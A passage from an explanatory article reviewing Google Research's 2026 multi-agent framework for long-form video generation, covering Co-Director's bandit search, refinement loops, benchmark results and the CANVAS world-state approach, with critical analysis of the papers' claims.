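# Google Research's system for automating coherent long-form video generation

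## What Google published, and why long generated video loses coherence

AI video generators turn a written description, often accompanied by one or two pictures, into video. Each run produces a clip a few seconds long. Advertisements and short films are longer, so making one with these tools means generating many clips and joining them. Each clip may look convincing on its own, but the joined video can be incoherent because a face or the layout of a room changes between clips. Research on long-form video generation looks for ways to keep the clips consistent.

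On 24 September 2026 two Google research scientists, Yale Song and Yiwen Song, took up the problem in Google Research's *Automating coherent long-form video generation*, a post on the division's blog. In a one-sentence summary they introduce "a unified multi-agent framework" that makes long video narratives on its own and overcomes two faults of existing tools, identity drift and cascading failures. An agent, in this setting, is a language model with a role, instructions and tools inside a larger process. The post links to four papers, which came out between March and May 2026:

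- Song, Pfister and Song (2026), in *VQQA*, improve a single clip. Agents ask questions about the clip, and the answers guide a rewrite of the prompt.
- Mondal, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CANVAS*, produce storyboards, sequences of still images for a story, and keep a record of its characters, places and objects as they go.
- Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Director*, make a whole short advertisement from a brief, and search for the creative direction that suits it best.
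- Do, Song and colleagues (2026), in *A2RD*, generate a long video clip by clip, and check and correct each clip before the next one starts.

Yale Song co-wrote all four papers, and Yiwen Song co-wrote all but A²RD. Researchers at the University of Maryland worked on CANVAS, and researchers at the National University of Singapore worked on A²RD. All four methods are training-free, meaning they direct existing models without changing their weights. According to Le Fil IA's *Google Research présente un co-réalisateur vidéo IA* (2026), the COLM conference accepted Co-Director and the EMNLP conference accepted CANVAS. Le Fil IA's article is a machine-written French summary of another site's article, so this information is second-hand at best.

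### How a model makes a clip, and how clips make a film

Most current video generators are diffusion models. In training, developers add random noise to real footage and the model learns to estimate that noise. To generate a clip, the model starts with a block of pure noise covering every frame and removes some of the noise at each step, guided by the text prompt. Do and colleagues used 30 steps when they ran two open models. The block is usually a compressed form of the video, which a decoder expands into full pictures at the end.

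According to *A Survey on Long-Video Storytelling Generation*, a 2025 review of 32 papers by Elmoghany, Rossi and colleagues, the most common design treats the whole clip as a single object in space and time. The network generates all the frames together and compares regions of one frame with regions of the others, so a face in the first second of a clip tends to match the face in the last.

The same design keeps clips short. If the network compares every region with every other, doubling a clip's length quadruples the number of comparisons, which soon exceeds what the hardware can handle. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Progressive Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models*, put the normal limit at around 10 seconds, or 240 frames, and attribute it to the amount of computation needed for training. The limit has risen only a little in everyday products, reaching 15 seconds in one of Google's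 by November 2026, according to gen-ai.news' *Generate longer AI videos with Omni 1.2 Flash in Google Vids* (2026).

The next clip comes from a separate run with fresh noise. In the VQQA paper, Song and colleagues write a generated video as

v = M(p, C)

where M is the model, p is the text prompt and C stands for any further conditions, such as reference images. The formula is simple, but it locates the problem. Anything that two clips should have in common has to reach the model through p or through C. Words alone are a narrow channel for this. "A grey-haired woman in a green cardigan" fits thousands of different women, and each new run may settle on another one.

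The simplest remedy is to reuse the last frame of each clip as the first frame of the next. Do and colleagues tested this on one-minute videos made from 40 prompts, with eight clips per video. With no link between clips, character consistency scored 0.27, where the maximum is 1. Reusing the last frame raised the score to 0.51, a large gain, though characters still changed a good deal. The last frame holds only what the camera showed at that moment, so if a woman had her back turned, the model has to invent her face again when she turns round. Any flaw in the frame carries into the next clip, so flaws build up along the chain. Xie and colleagues say the method also causes abrupt scene changes and unnatural motion.

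Film-makers use a storyboard to plan shots, the stretches of film between cuts. It sets out the shots in order, as drawings or descriptions, before filming. To generate video in a similar way, a language model describes each shot, an image model turns the description into a keyframe, and the video model animates from there. A keyframe is a still image that fixes how a clip begins or ends. In the formula, the keyframe is an entry in C, and it carries far more detail than a sentence can.

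Elmoghany and colleagues point out that this two-stage approach lets developers stitch clips into videos of any length, but it adds delay and often requires a second model for the stills. The video model also treats the keyframe as correct, so any mistake in the still image carries over into the film.

### Two demands: the look and the story

Do and colleagues separate two problems in making long video coherent. The first is temporal consistency, which requires people, places and movement to carry over properly from one moment to the next. The second is narrative coherence, which requires events to develop in a way that makes sense.

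Take an invented story of four shots.

1. Ilse, a clockmaker with grey hair and a green cardigan, winds a brass clock on the shelf beside her window.
2. She carries the clock across the town square in the rain.
3. A boy opens a door and takes the clock from her.
4. Back in the workshop, Ilse looks at the gap on the shelf.

Drift is an unintended change in a character, place, object or storyline as a video goes on. For example, Ilse's hair turns brown in the second shot, or the window moves to the opposite wall in the fourth, and nothing in the story accounts for the change. Sometimes consistency requires a change. If the script had Ilse put on a raincoat before she went out, showing her in a green cardigan in the square would be an error. Under Mondal and colleagues' definition, characters keep their identity unless the plot changes their appearance, and objects change state when events in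 the story change them.

Suppose the fourth shot matches the first in every detail, including the brass clock on the shelf. A program that compared the two pictures would find them consistent. But the boy has the clock, and the ending depends on it being gone from the shelf. Mondal and colleagues call such leftovers "ghost" objects. To avoid this one, a system needs a record of what has happened in the story as well as a picture of the room.

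Measurements also show that a system can do better on one of the two demands and worse on the other. In the one-minute test, Do and colleagues also ran VideoMemory, an earlier system that keeps a bank of reference pictures of its characters and places. It kept characters more consistent than last-frame chaining did, scoring 0.57 against 0.51, but it scored lower for narrative, 0.67 against 0.75. Gemini 3 Pro, a multimodal model (a language model that also takes in images, video or sound), judged the narrative. Do and colleagues attributed the weak narrative to a forced change of shot at every clip, which made the surroundings repetitive or inconsistent. The prompts in that test described one continuous scene, which suits chaining. On three-minute stories with many scenes, VideoMemory scored higher for narrative than chaining did, 0.85 against 0.63. A single score for "coherence" would hide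 these differences and how much they depend on the kind of story tested.

Do and colleagues tested earlier systems on five-minute stories of 40 scenes, and every system became less consistent when compared over longer stretches of scenes. Places were the hardest to keep stable, and objects the easiest. Even a low error rate per clip leaves many videos of this length with a fault. If each clip has a 95 percent chance of keeping Ilse's face right, and the chances are independent, all 40 clips come out right about 13 percent of the time. At 99 percent per clip, the figure is 67 percent. Real errors tend to cluster, since one bad frame can spoil the clips after it. At the same average error rate, clustering leaves more videos with no faults, but the videos that do have faults have more of them.

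### The chain of agents, and why early errors survive

Writing 40 prompts by hand and comparing the results by eye is tedious, so developers have handed the work to chains of agents that imitate a film crew. One agent writes the script and another expands it into a storyboard. An image model then draws the characters and keyframes, a video model turns the keyframes into clips, and a last step adds sound and joins the clips. In the Co-Director paper, Song and colleagues call these "waterfall" chains because work moves only forward from one step to the next.

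A chain of this kind saves the user a lot of work, but it does not by itself produce coherence. Do and colleagues tested MovieAgent, an earlier system with a hierarchy of agents. On the one-minute videos it scored 0.50 for characters, slightly worse than last-frame chaining, and 0.61 for narrative, clearly worse. At three minutes it was again behind on both measures. These figures come from a rival team. The one-minute prompts also put a system that plans in separate shots at a disadvantage, so the three-minute result is stronger evidence.

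A cascading failure is an early error that passes on to every later step in such a chain. In the Ilse example, the script specifies a brass clock, but the agent that writes the storyboard shortens this to "a clock". Working only from that description, the image model draws a plastic alarm clock, and that picture becomes the reference for every later shot. The video model animates it faithfully, so the boy receives a plastic alarm clock while the narrator, whose lines come straight from the script, talks about polished brass. Every step after the storyboard worked correctly.

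A cascading failure has to be repaired differently from drift. Drift makes shots inconsistent, so comparing neighbouring shots can reveal it. After a cascading failure, the shots may match perfectly and all be wrong, so a check on the pictures alone would miss the plastic clock. If someone noticed the clock in the third shot and regenerated only that shot, Ilse would carry a plastic clock across the square and the boy would take a brass one from her, which would make the film worse. The error has to be fixed where it began, and everything after that point has to be made again.

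The error persists in the usual chain for three reasons. Each later step takes the previous step's output as given and often doesn't receive the original request. Nothing sends the work back to an earlier step. The material also becomes more specific at each step, which makes the error harder to fix. A missing word is easy to restore in a script, but once the error has carried over into four clips with matching sound, fixing it requires several runs of the most expensive model.

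Mondal and colleagues offer some direct evidence that faults in the stills reach the finished video. They took keyframes from several storyboard systems, used each set to start clips in Google's Veo 3.1 with identical prompts, and joined the clips into videos of about a minute and a half. Only the storyboards differed, so any systematic difference between the videos had to come from them. An AI judge scored the videos on eight measures of film quality. Storyboards that kept characters and settings consistent led to better videos, with CANVAS scoring highest overall. Mondal and colleagues also suggest that the video model may amplify a flaw in a keyframe. This is plausible, but they did not measure the same flaw before and after animation, which they would need to do to show it.

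Suppose a judge gives the finished film of Ilse 55 points out of 100 because the ending falls flat. The script may never have explained why the clock mattered to her, or the storyboard may have framed the last shot too widely for anyone to see the gap on the shelf. The video model may have given her an odd smile, or the music may be too cheerful. A single score doesn't show which of these is at fault. The difficulty of telling which step caused a good or bad final result is called the credit assignment problem, a term Song and colleagues trace to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. A chess player faces the same difficulty after losing a game and trying to work out which of forty moves lost it.

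Within a single neural network, training software uses calculus to work backwards from the error and compute how much each weight contributed. This method fails for a chain of agents because written prompts and finished pictures link the models, and no derivative can pass back through them. Trial and error is possible, but five steps with three reasonable options each give 3⁵, or 243, different films to make and compare. In their main tests, Song and colleagues allowed Co-Director four full attempts per advertisement.

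Other people's finished films do not help much either, because a good film shows the result of its makers' decisions but not the decisions themselves. Deng (2026) encountered this problem in *WeVisCut* while training a model to assemble long videos from narration. Deng inferred the editing choices that probably lay behind 3,750 finished videos, then checked the reconstructions by carrying them out again.

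### One system or four?

The papers describe four methods, each with its own starting point, output and tests. These methods are more loosely connected than the phrase "unified multi-agent framework" suggests. The phrase implies a single program in which Co-Director would choose the approach, CANVAS draw the storyboard, A²RD generate the clips and VQQA polish them.

| Method | Paper | Starts from | Produces | Length in the tests |
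|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQQA | Song and colleagues | a prompt, sometimes with images | an improved clip | one clip |
| CANVAS | Mondal and colleagues | a list of shot descriptions | still images | no video in the main tests; about 1.5 minutes in a side test |
| Co-Director | Song and colleagues | a short brief and pictures of the product | an advertisement with sound | 12 seconds, in four shots |
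| A²RD | Do and colleagues | a storyline, or a request from which to plan one | a long video | 1 to 10 minutes |

None of the four papers reports an experiment that combines two of the methods, and they barely cite one another. The Co-Director and CANVAS papers cite none of the other three, and VQQA came first. Do and colleagues cite VQQA, but only in a list of methods that, in their view, address the quality of single clips and not the links between them.

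The four methods also overlap too much to be combined without changes. Co-Director, CANVAS and A²RD each have their own procedure for generating and checking keyframes, and A²RD also rewrites prompts, as VQQA does. An engineer combining the four would have to choose which version of each step to keep. The gains might not add up either, since a second method adds less when the first has already fixed the same fault.

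"Unified" fits the four papers in a weaker sense, though "family" is probably the most accurate word. They share authors and mostly use the same models: Gemini for language and judging, Google's image models for stills, and Veo for video. In all four, a multimodal model examines what another model has made, and the system then picks the best version or tries again. Le Fil IA describes the release as a suite of four frameworks called "AI Video Co-Director", but in the post itself that name labels only the link to the Co-Director paper.

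In its summary, Google Research promises that the system works autonomously and that the videos are long. Co-Director provides the best evidence of autonomy, since it turns a brief into a finished advertisement with voice and music, but that advertisement lasts 12 seconds. The evidence for length comes almost entirely from A²RD, which Do and colleagues ran on ten stories of ten minutes each. The benchmark supplied each story scene by scene, so the system did not have to invent a plot.

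## Co-Director: searching for a creative direction

Co-Director turns a short brief and a few pictures of a product into an advertisement with a voice-over and music. Song and colleagues try to keep the result coherent in two ways. First, the system makes the whole advertisement four times, trying different creative directions, and keeps the best version. It picks the directions with an algorithm for the multi-armed bandit problem, a problem in statistics about choosing between options of unknown value. Second, within each attempt, a language model checks the script and the keyframes and sends faulty ones back before later steps build on them.

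### From a brief to an advertisement

Suppose Ilse, the clockmaker from the earlier example, wants to advertise her brass clock. She supplies a logo, a photograph of the clock and a line about the customers she hopes to reach.

The orchestrator agent reads this request first. It sorts the text into brand, product and audience, and labels each picture by its role, such as "logo" or "product". It then takes a creative direction from the bandit algorithm and turns it into separate instructions for the other agents. In the paper's example of a family car advertisement, when the direction called for a cinematic look, the instructions specified deep shadows at dusk for the keyframe agent and slow, gliding camera movements for the video agent. Because one agent writes all the instructions, the others are less likely to interpret the direction in conflicting ways.

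The pre-production agent plans the film. It adds detail about the place and the audience, then writes a storyline scene by scene. If the storyline includes a person, prop or place that Ilse hasn't supplied a picture of, an image model generates one. For characters, it also designs clothes that suit the script and makes a collage showing the person from several angles. The system stores these pictures as anchor images and reuses them to keep each character, place or object looking the same. Finally, the agent writes a storyboard, which sets out the action, setting, camera work and length of each shot and lists who and what appears in it. The storyboard also describes the voice-over and the mood of the music.

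The production agent turns the storyboard into pictures and sound. For each shot *i*, it makes a keyframe *k* and then a clip *c*. In slightly simplified notation, the two steps are

kᵢ = Frame(sᵢ, V, θ)

cᵢ = Video(sᵢ, kᵢ, θ)

where sᵢ is the storyboard's description of the shot, V is the collection of anchor images and θ is the creative direction. Consistency between shots depends mainly on V, since every keyframe draws on the same pictures. The clip model works from the keyframe and the description alone. If a customer walks into Ilse's shop after the shot has begun, his face is not in the keyframe, so the model has to invent it. The shots in the tests lasted three seconds on average, which left little time for this to happen.

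The same agent creates one voice-over and one piece of music for the whole film, so the sound stays consistent across cuts. A post-production agent then joins the clips and adds the sound. Song and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro for language tasks, Nano Banana Pro for the stills, Veo 3.1 for the clips and two other Google models for speech and music.

### Checking the script and the keyframes

A chain like this is prone to cascading failures, so Song and colleagues added a self-refinement loop at two points. In each loop, a model scores and criticises an output, and the system uses the criticism to produce a new version. The loop stops when the score reaches a set threshold or after three retries, and the system keeps the best attempt.

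The storyline loop awards up to 20 points each for the opening, the plot, the role of the product, the emotional effect and faithfulness to the brief. One of the paper's examples concerns a fictional product called AlphaFoo-Desk. Despite its name, the brief describes it as a computer case, and the target customers are women who edit video in Burbank, California. In the first draft of the script, the product was a motorised standing desk that "smoothly adjusts to her perfect ergonomic height". The checking model flagged that the brief describes a computer case and that the key moment belonged to the case, "not the table it sits on". In the new draft, a spherical computer glows softly as it finishes processing the editor's video.

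The check worked because the checking model, unlike the later steps in the usual chain, received the original brief. The check also came early, when the repair required only one rewrite of a short script.

The model looks at all four keyframes together. In the paper's example, the first keyframe showed a young brunette, while the reference picture and two later keyframes showed an older woman with grey hair. The setting also changed from a home studio to a laboratory and then to a glass-walled office. Each picture might have passed on its own, but by comparing them the model found the mismatch and identified the faulty frames, so the image model could then redraw only those.

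Song and colleagues do not report how often the loops catch or miss errors. No loop checks the storyboard or the finished clips. Suppose Ilse's storyline says it is raining but the storyboard leaves the rain out. According to the checking prompt in the paper's appendix, the model that checks the keyframes receives the brief, the reference pictures and the keyframes, but not the storyline. A dry town square would pass this check, even if the narrator later mentioned the rain. A clip with a melting hand would also reach the finished film, and the only remedy would be to choose one of the other three films.

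### The bandit problem and the ten options

A gambler faces a row of slot machines, the "one-armed bandits" that give the problem its name. Each machine has its own average payout, which the gambler can only estimate by playing it repeatedly, because each payout depends partly on luck. If the gambler always returns to the machine that has paid best so far, they may never find a better one, but playing every machine equally wastes money on the bad ones. A good strategy mixes exploration (trying unfamiliar machines) with exploitation (returning to those that have paid well).

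Researchers call each slot machine an arm. In Co-Director, the arms are creative options, a pull is making a complete advertisement, and the payout is the score that a multimodal model, used as a judge, gives the finished video. Song and colleagues group the options under three headings taken from marketing and media research.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Creative strategy: what the advertisement communicates | informational (what the product does); transformational (how it changes the buyer's feelings or way of life); comparative (how it differs from a competitor or the usual standard) |
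| Narrative mode: how it tells this | analytical (an argument without a plot); vignette (atmospheric slices of life); narrative drama (a character, a conflict and a resolution) |
| Visual style: how it looks and sounds | Clarity/Energy (bright, with fast cuts); Cinematic Premium (dramatic shadows and slow camera work); Minimalist Focus (plain, bright backgrounds and tiny movements); Kinetic Grit (dark, with a handheld camera or drone) |

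Every film needs one option from each row, so there are 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 combinations. Song and colleagues treat each option as an arm and keep a running average for it, which makes 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 arms. If each combination were an arm, trying them all once would take 36 films. After each film, the judge gives separate scores out of 100 for the strategy, the narrative mode and the style. Each score updates only the average for the option it rates, so the system effectively runs three small bandits side by side.

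The algorithm also gets a warm start from a language model, which estimates before the first film how well each option will work for the product and audience. For a handmade clock, it might rate an emotional strategy higher than a list of technical features.

Song and colleagues use a rule called UCB1, short for "upper confidence bound", which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002. They name the rule without printing it. In its standard form, it gives each arm *j* an index

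Uⱼ = x̄ⱼ + √(2 ln n / nⱼ)

where x̄ⱼ is the arm's average reward so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, nⱼ is the number of times the arm has had a pull, and n is the total number of pulls. UCB1 first pulls every arm once. From then on, it pulls whichever arm has the highest index.

The first term favours arms with high average rewards so far. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as an arm is pulled more. The bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality. After nⱼ pulls of an arm, the probability that its observed average falls short of its true average by more than *a* is at most e^(−2nⱼa²). Substituting the bonus for *a* gives 1/n⁴, where n is the total number of pulls across all arms. After ten pulls in total, the probability that an arm's true average exceeds its index is therefore at most one in 10,000.

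### One round with invented numbers

This example uses invented numbers and covers only the choice of strategy for Ilse's advertisement. The warm start's estimates are 0.60 for the informational strategy, 0.75 for the transformational one and 0.50 for the comparative one. Song and colleagues do not give the weight of these estimates, so here each is assumed to count as one imaginary film.

At the start every strategy has one imaginary film behind it, so all three get the same bonus and the highest estimate wins. Co-Director makes a transformational film about a clock that three generations of a family have wound. The judge gives the strategy a respectable 70 out of 100. The average for the transformational strategy is now (0.75 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.725, and the indices for the second film are:

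| Strategy | Average | Films counted | Bonus | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | 0.600 | 1 | 1.67 | 2.27 |
| Transformational | 0.725 | 2 | 1.18 | 1.90 |
| Comparative | 0.500 | 1 | 1.67 | 2.17 |

The transformational strategy still has the best average but now the lowest index, so the second film will be informational. Even a perfect score of 100 for the first film would not have changed this, since it would have raised the strategy's index only to 2.05. At this stage the bonuses differ by about half the whole scoring scale, much more than the realistic differences between advertisements.

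### What UCB1 can learn in four films

The third film in this example would be comparative, again almost regardless of the scores. By the fourth film, every strategy has had one real test and the bonuses are equal again, so the judge's scores now decide the choice, and UCB1 goes back to the strategy with the best average. The same happens with the three narrative modes. But there are four visual styles, so the fourth film has to use the one not yet tested.

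Four films require twelve choices, three per film. Under the standard rule, the scores from earlier films determine only two of these choices, the strategy and the narrative mode of the last film. Those two choices are based on only one score per option, plus the warm start's estimate.

Giving the warm start more weight would change this. If each estimate counted as ten films instead of one, the bonuses would be small and nearly equal, and the algorithm would keep returning to the options the language model rated highest. The paper's one published example suggests the weight is lower than that. In the first three attempts at the car advertisement, Co-Director never repeated a strategy, narrative mode or style, which is consistent with the standard rule.

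UCB1 is known for a long-run guarantee that the total loss from pulling inferior arms grows only with the logarithm of the number of pulls. Over four films, this guarantee sets no meaningful limit. If one option is 10 points worse than the best, the 2002 proof limits how many times UCB1 will choose it, but that limit drops below the total number of films only after about 7,000 of them. In practice UCB1 learns faster than the proof requires, though not in four steps. Song and colleagues acknowledge that theorists usually study bandits over thousands of rounds, but write that they aim to find a good direction on a small budget, since every pull requires a complete production.

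With so few films, Co-Director's search is better described as a systematic pass through the options. The language model decides the order, the system tries the alternatives before repeating any option, and the last film combines the strategy and narrative mode that scored best. This could still be useful, because four random draws would cover only about 7.5 of the ten options on average and would have a 9 percent chance of including all four visual styles.

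### GenAd-Bench and the main scores

To test the system, Song and colleagues built GenAd-Bench, a collection of 400 advertising tasks. They used Gemini 3 Pro to create 50 fictional brands with four products each, from food and fashion to industrial equipment, and an image model to generate the logos and product images. They checked the images by hand and regenerated about 15 percent of the product images. Fictional products avoid copyright problems and cannot have appeared in any video model's training data.

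Each of the 200 products comes with two target audiences, one typical and one unexpected. A brief lists the brand, the product, and the audience's gender, age, location and interest. One brief is for a dog food advertisement aimed at young police officers in Brussels who work with dogs. Such precise targeting raises concerns, but it makes the tasks easier to score because a judge can check whether the film fits the audience.

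Song and colleagues used 200 of the tasks to tune the system and reported results on the other 200, of which 160 involve kinds of products that also appear in the tuning set and 40 come from new industries such as jewellery and pets. They give one average for both groups, so their results do not show whether Co-Director did worse in unfamiliar industries. They also describe the dataset as open, though in June 2026 their project page still listed it as "Coming Soon".

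Gemini 3 Pro scored each video from 0 to 100 on four measures: how faithfully it shows the logo and product, how well it fits the audience, how persuasive it is, and how good it looks. The table gives the average of the four, along with human ratings from a smaller study.

| System | AI judge, out of 100 | People, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Co-Director, four attempts | 81.4 | 3.96 |
| Random search, four attempts | 75.7 | not rated |
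| Base pipeline, one attempt | 68.5 | not rated |
| MovieAgent | 65.3 | 3.22 |
| Wan 2.6 | 65.0 | 3.48 |
| Veo 3.1 | 63.6 | 3.71 |
| AniMaker | 62.2 | 3.07 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 58.4 | 3.59 |

Veo, Wan and Kling are video models that worked from a single prompt. To make the comparison fair, Song and colleagues ran two earlier agent systems, MovieAgent and AniMaker, with Veo 3.1 and scripts by Gemini 3 Pro. The base pipeline is Co-Director without its refinement loops or search. Random search also makes four films and keeps the best, but it picks the creative directions at random.

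Co-Director leads Veo 3.1, the model that makes its clips, by 17.8 points. Based on the other rows, the base pipeline accounts for 4.9 of those points, the step to random search for 7.2, and the bandit with its warm start for the remaining 5.7. Random search therefore provides 56 percent of the 12.9-point gain over the base pipeline. It appears to use the same refinement loops as Co-Director, so the 7.2 points include the effect of both those loops and having four films to choose from.

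Keeping the best of several attempts, known as Best-of-N, raises scores even if the system learns nothing between attempts. If the scores of single films vary around their average with a standard deviation of 7 points, the best of four will on average score about 7 points above it. Song and colleagues did not test the best of four Veo 3.1 videos, so Veo did not have this advantage.

They also ran both kinds of search for ten rounds. Co-Director was ahead from the first round but soon levelled off, while random search kept improving and nearly caught up. The bandit has no scores to learn from in the first round, so the early lead must come from the warm start, which is a language model's prediction of what will suit the product. The paper lacks a useful control in which the language model chooses all four directions in advance, without using the judge's scores. The early lead is still useful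 to someone who can afford to make only one or two films.

The benchmark's scoring instructions also take points off for "high-key" lighting, which is bright and has few shadows, and reward moody light and a glow around the product. But high-key lighting is the defining feature of Clarity/Energy, one of Co-Director's four styles, so a film that followed this style perfectly would lose points. Trying several styles makes it more likely that at least one film has the lighting the benchmark rewards, while a system that makes a single film may not produce it.

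### What people thought of the films

For 50 of the tasks, Song and colleagues asked five people to rate each video from 1 to 5 on the same four measures. Co-Director scored highest on every measure and averaged 3.96, compared with 3.71 for Veo 3.1.

The human ratings support the claim that Co-Director makes better advertisements than its video model does from a single prompt, but they show a smaller improvement than the AI judge's scores do. The gap of a quarter of a point in the human ratings is about 6 percent of their scale's range, while the AI judge's gap of 17.8 points is nearly 18 percent of its range. The paper gives no margin of error for the human ratings, and the AI judge agreed with the raters less closely than they agreed with one another.

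People also rated Veo 3.1 on its own well above MovieAgent and AniMaker, even though both used Veo for their clips. For visual quality, Veo scored 3.32, AniMaker 2.50 and MovieAgent 2.31. Adding a chain of agents to a good video model can therefore make the result worse, so Co-Director's small lead is more impressive than it looks.

Nobody rated the films from random search or the base pipeline, so the human ratings support the system as a whole but cannot show whether the bandit adds anything people would notice.

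### Removing one part at a time

Song and colleagues again used the AI judge to evaluate eight versions of Co-Director in an ablation, a test that removes one part of a system to see what that part contributes.

| Version | Average | Faithfulness to logo and product |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 79.0 | 79.8 |
| No warm start | 77.3 | 78.2 |
| One overall score in place of three separate ones | 76.4 | 74.8 |
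| No storyline loop | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| No keyframe loop | 71.5 | 70.0 |
| Neither loop | 69.4 | 68.1 |
| Both loops, no bandit | 68.2 | 66.2 |
| No loops and no bandit | 67.2 | 65.4 |

The full system scores 79.0 here and 81.4 in the main test, and the paper does not explain the difference. Song and colleagues may have used different tasks, in which case the comparisons within this table would still be fair. Or they may have run the system again, and if scores can vary by 2.4 points between runs, the warm start's 1.7-point effect could be chance.

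The keyframe loop matters more than the storyline loop. Removing it lowers the average by 7.5 points and faithfulness to the logo and product by 9.8, as one would expect from a check that compares the pictures with the reference images. Removing the storyline loop lowers the average by 5.0 points. Song and colleagues write that this mainly hurts persuasiveness and fit with the audience, but their results only partly support this. Persuasiveness did fall most, by 6.3 points, but fit with the audience fell least, by 2.4, while faithfulness to the product and visual quality each fell by more than five.

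The loops and the bandit also interact in a way that is hard to explain. Compared with the version that has neither, the loops alone raise the average by 1.0 point, the bandit alone raises it by 2.2, and both together raise it by 11.8. Without the loops, faults in the script and keyframes may hold back all four films, leaving little to gain from choosing among them, but then the loops should improve a single film by more than one point.

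The number of films each version made also complicates the comparison. Song and colleagues call the version without loops or bandit "single-pass", meaning it makes one film. They do not say whether the version with loops but no bandit made one film or four. If it made one, only part of the 10.8-point gap between it and the full system is due to the bandit, because the full system also had four films to choose from. The comparison with random search better measures what the bandit and its warm start add, since both systems made four films.

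### Whether separate scores solve the credit assignment problem

Song and colleagues write that the bandit "analytically bypasses" the credit assignment problem because the judge scores the strategy, the narrative mode and the style separately. According to the paper, these scores reflect whether the creative direction worked, regardless of glitches from the video model.

The judge's instructions, which Song and colleagues print in an appendix, do not fit this description. They require that scores for the creative direction "must be directionally consistent" with scores for the film's quality, so poor execution, such as a lack of coherence, has to lower the score of the corresponding creative choice. If the video model gives Ilse six fingers and the film loses points for it, the emotional strategy may lose points too, and the bandit will then learn that emotional advertisements for clocks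 score poorly.

Even with better instructions, the separation between the three options' effects would rest only on the judge's opinion. All three shape the same film, and watching one film cannot show how it would have turned out with a different strategy. An experimenter would find out by changing only the strategy. In the car example, Co-Director changed all three options with every new film, which makes their effects harder to tell apart.

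Keeping separate averages also assumes that a good option is good in any combination. Suppose, with invented scores, that facts suit an argument and emotion suits a drama:

| | Analytical | Narrative drama |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | 80 | 50 |
| Transformational | 50 | 80 |

If the judge's separate scores follow the film's quality, every option here averages 65, so the averages don't show that two of the combinations are much better than the others. A bandit with a separate arm for each combination could learn which combinations are better, but it would need many more films. Co-Director would still keep an 80-point film if it happened to make one, because it picks the final version by overall quality.

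The best evidence for separate scores is an ablation in which the average fell by 2.6 points when one overall score replaced them. The drop is surprisingly large because, under standard UCB1, the scores hardly influence the first three films, so the change could matter only through the fourth. If the fourth film is the best a quarter of the time, it would have to be about ten points better in those cases to move the average this much. Either Co-Director's bandit differs from the standard rule, or chance explains part of the drop.

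The bandit also doesn't solve much of the credit assignment problem. Its scores don't identify whether the script, a keyframe, a clip or the music was responsible for a poor film. The judge is instructed to name the stage most at fault, but as the paper describes the search, only the three scores guide the next attempt. The refinement loops within an attempt do more to locate errors, since each examines one step before the next begins.

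### Twelve seconds and still images

The finished advertisements in these tests had four shots and lasted 12 seconds. On the project page, Song and colleagues describe Co-Director as a generator of "long-form video". The field uses the term loosely, and videos of 5 to 16 seconds often count as long-form, according to Elmoghany and colleagues. Ordinary users can already make videos of this length without a team of agents. Android Authority reported in June 2026 that Google Vids, a video editor, had gained a button that adds eight seconds to Veo's typical eight-second clips.

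Short advertisements test consistency across cuts, since the same person and product have to appear in four separately generated shots, but they cannot test whether a system keeps track of a long story. Errors also have little time to build up, and the keyframe loop can compare every pair of shots because there are only six pairs. A film of 40 scenes would have 780, and Song and colleagues do not test the loop on a sequence of that length.

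Song and colleagues claim on the project page that Co-Director can handle "almost any cinematic storytelling task", not just advertising. Their evidence is a test on ViStoryBench-Lite, a public benchmark for illustrating stories. The benchmark provides a finished shot-by-shot script and reference pictures of the characters, and the system has to produce still images. The researchers therefore switched off the parts of Co-Director that write scripts and generate video, but kept the keyframe agent, the refinement loop and the bandit.

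Co-Director was clearly best at matching the reference pictures. It scored 0.499 for style, against 0.346 for the next-best system, and 0.499 for characters, against 0.433. The paper claims the highest score for keeping characters consistent from one image to the next, but its table shows an older system, MMStoryAgent, slightly ahead at 0.598 to 0.593. Co-Director's average score for following the script was 3.166, barely above AniMaker's 3.128.

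Co-Director did worse at showing the right number of characters, and three of the four rival systems beat it. Song and colleagues attribute this to the image model adding passers-by to busy scenes, which they argue makes the pictures more realistic. That may be true of a crowded street, but an extra person in Ilse's workshop would be a mistake. The rival systems came from the benchmark's public leaderboard, and Song and colleagues do not report rerunning them with Co-Director's image model, so part of Co-Director's lead may come from a newer model.

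## CANVAS: keeping a record of the story's world

CANVAS turns a list of shot descriptions into a storyboard of still images. A separate video model has to turn these images into video, using them as keyframes. Mondal and colleagues designed CANVAS for stories in which characters change clothes, objects move or disappear, and the camera returns to a place from several shots earlier. Before the system draws anything, a language model works out what each character is wearing in every shot, where the shot takes place and what has happened to each important object. The system then draws the shots in order and saves pictures of the people, places and objects as it goes. The written plan and the saved pictures form an explicit world state, a record of the story's world that changes as the story does.

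### Why the previous image is not enough

Ilse's story ends in the workshop where it began, but the shot just before the ending shows a boy at a door. If the image model receives only that previous image, it has no information about Ilse's shelf, window or walls. It will draw a different workshop, though probably a convincing one. *R2M-Bench* (2026), a test of how well video models remember places they have already shown, counts it as a distinct kind of failure when a new scene is plausible and resembles the old one but is a different place. Ma (2026), in *Can 4D Foundation Models Remember?*, compared models' output with 360-degree footage, which also records what lies outside the camera's view. The models stayed consistent only in the short term, and did significantly worse once objects had left the view.

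One alternative is to give the model every earlier image. The workshop would then be available, but the model would have to identify which images still apply. *PROPS* (2026) tests image generators on this task. The generator receives all the earlier images and scripts of a storyboard and has to draw an object as it looked in the last image that showed it in its place, which may be eight shots back. In one version of the test, the opening image shows the object's old look and a later line of the script says that someone replaced the object, so a generator that copies the opening image gets it wrong.

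A bank of reference pictures can go out of date in the same way. VideoMemory, the earlier system that keeps such a bank, could retrieve a picture of Ilse's shelf that still shows the clock there after the boy has it. Mondal and colleagues argue that VideoMemory doesn't plan how the story changes what a picture should show.

### The plan

CANVAS starts from shot descriptions s₁ to s_T and fills in three lists:

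C(c, t) = the appearance of character c in shot t

L(s_t) = the place where shot t happens

O(o, t) = the state of object o in shot t

For places, the language model groups the shots by location and gives each location one fixed name, so that different descriptions of the same room refer to one place. It also marks whether a shot opens a new place, continues the previous shot or returns to a known place. For characters, it goes through the story one person at a time and assigns a label such as "blue_dress", which stays the same until it changes in the story.

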